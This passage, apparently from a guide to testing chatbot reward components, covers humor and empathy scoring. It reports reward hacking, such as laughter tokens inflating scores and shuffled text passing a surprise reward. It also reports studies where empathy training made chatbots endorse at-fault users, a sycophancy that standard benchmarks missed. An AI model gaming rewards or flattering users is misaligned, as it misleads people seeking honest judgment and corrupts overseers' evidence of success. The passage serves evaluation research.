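| "Haha!" | +6.36 | About 0 |
| "(laughs)" | +7.11 | +2.06 |
| "xD" and three emoji | Not stated | +4.4 to +5.6 |
| "Nice!" | +1.19 | Not stated |
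| "Okay." | −0.04 | Not stated |

An increase of 6.36 makes laughter about 580 times as likely. Deleting laughter blocked only the forms on Larson's list, which was incomplete. The deletion also had to cover both speakers, because the model was more likely to predict further laughter when the other person had already laughed, and the chatbot got credit for it. The chatbots Larson trained did not exploit the remaining gaps, though they might with longer or stronger training.

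Another candidate reward was meant to measure surprise. A reply passed if it was unlike an ordinary continuation of the conversation but closer to one that a model had written with a twist in mind. In Larson's test, 12 of 50 witty replies passed, as did 13 of 50 replies with their words in random order. A fluency check detected the shuffled replies perfectly, but the reward that combined surprise with fluency also rejected some witty replies and failed further tests, so Larson abandoned it.

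The developer therefore needs to test the component on funny remarks that lack the usual cues, such as deadpan jokes, as well as on nonsense. After each repair, the component should still score these jokes highly.

To test an empathy component, the developer can attach "I'm so sorry, that must be hard" to a reply that ignores the user's problem. Agreement needs a separate test. The developer can write two replies to the traveler who blames the cancelled flight on an old complaint. Both acknowledge the anger equally warmly, but one corrects the belief and the other endorses it. If people rate the two replies as equally empathetic, the component should too.

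### Training a chatbot on the component

All of these tests use replies that someone chose in advance, but optimization may find high-scoring replies that nobody thought to test. Best-of-N sampling is a good first test because it takes little compute. The component scores sets of 4, 16 and then 64 replies, and people judge whether the highest-scoring reply keeps getting funnier. If the scores keep rising but the human ratings don't, the component is rewarding something other than humor. Reinforcement learning is a stricter test because it changes what the chatbot writes.

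Larson trained a chatbot with reinforcement learning in three successive runs. The training reward combined predicted laughter with rewards for staying on topic and avoiding repetition. In the second run, predicted laughter had 60% of the weight but rose by only 0.0032 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Larson rescored the same conversations with laughter deleted from the text, the gain shrank to 0.0001.

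In the final run, the combined evaluation score rose by 0.0903, from 0.6516 to 0.7419. The humor part rose by 0.0092, short of the 0.015 target Larson had set in advance. Two repeat evaluations on new conversations gave humor gains of 0.0148 and 0.0086.

The formula for the combined score shows how little humor contributed:

$$C = F\,(1 - S)\,(1 + 0.5\,T)\,B$$

Here $F$ is the share of replies that stay on topic, $S$ measures repetition, $T$ is the humor part, and $B$ is 0 if any reply breaks a formatting rule and 1 otherwise. Since $F$, $1-S$ and $B$ can't exceed 1, raising $T$ by 0.0092 in every conversation adds at most 0.0046 to $C$, or about a twentieth of the gain. Much of the rest came from a drop in the number of conversations that scored zero, from 184 to 110 out of 1,000.

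Larson's humor run was successful by its combined score, but predicted laughter rose only slightly. A developer should report the humor score separately and have people rate the chatbot's replies, because the scorer that guided the training can't provide independent evidence that the training worked. Nobody rated Larson's trained chatbot, so we don't know whether the small gain in predicted laughter made it funnier.

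The same applies to side effects. Liu and colleagues checked their trained chatbots for verbosity as well as quality. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on a judge model's empathy scores, with smaller terms for length and general quality. The trained model's score on a counseling test rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while its accuracy on trivia fell from 35% to 29%. Its score on a measure of honesty fell by the same amount, a difference of only about eight of 125 questions. This was a single run, with no comparison run that left out the empathy reward.

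### Empathy that turns into agreement

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled experiment on whether training for empathy teaches a chatbot to agree with people. The researchers trained the same chatbot in conversations with simulated users and used the users' emotional reactions as the reward. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of such users from 0% to 50% and kept the rest of the training the same.

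They then tested the chatbots on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal disputes. In half of them, Reddit users had judged the author to be at fault. Before training, the chatbot told 34% of the at-fault authors that they were not in the wrong, without mentioning anything they had done wrong. Training without validation-seeking users left this rate between 34% and 36%. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users raised it by 3 to 4 points.

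The chatbots could still distinguish at-fault authors from the others about as well as before, but they sided with everyone more readily. Asking for honesty barely helped. The rate at which the chatbots sided with at-fault authors rose by 11 points when those authors asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they didn't ask.

A reward that never mentions agreement can have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotional reactions with a judge's rating of the whole conversation. The judge couldn't see the users' private wishes, and its instructions didn't mention agreement, but it could read the users' responses. Among at-fault authors who asked for honesty, the chatbot trained with 50% validation-seeking users still took the author's side 13 points more often than the one trained with none, compared with 17 points more often under the original reward.

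Standard tests did not detect the change. On EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence, scores had no clear relation to the share of validation-seeking users. Another benchmark's measure of validation counted most warm replies as validating even when they also pointed out the author's fault, so it couldn't distinguish warmth from agreement. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers a rating scale that people and judge models can use, and warns that the qualities that make a chatbot seem understanding may also make it sycophantic.

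Neither Zhang and colleagues' reward nor Larson's came from rewrite pairs, but an empathy component that does could teach the same habit if its more empathetic replies also tend to take the user's side. The developer can check by training one chatbot with the component and another without it, then comparing how often each endorses users who are right and users who are wrong. Some of the test messages should ask for an honest answer. Zhang and colleagues compared six publicly released chatbots trained for empathy with the models they started from, and five had become more likely to reassure people who were at fault and had asked for the truth.
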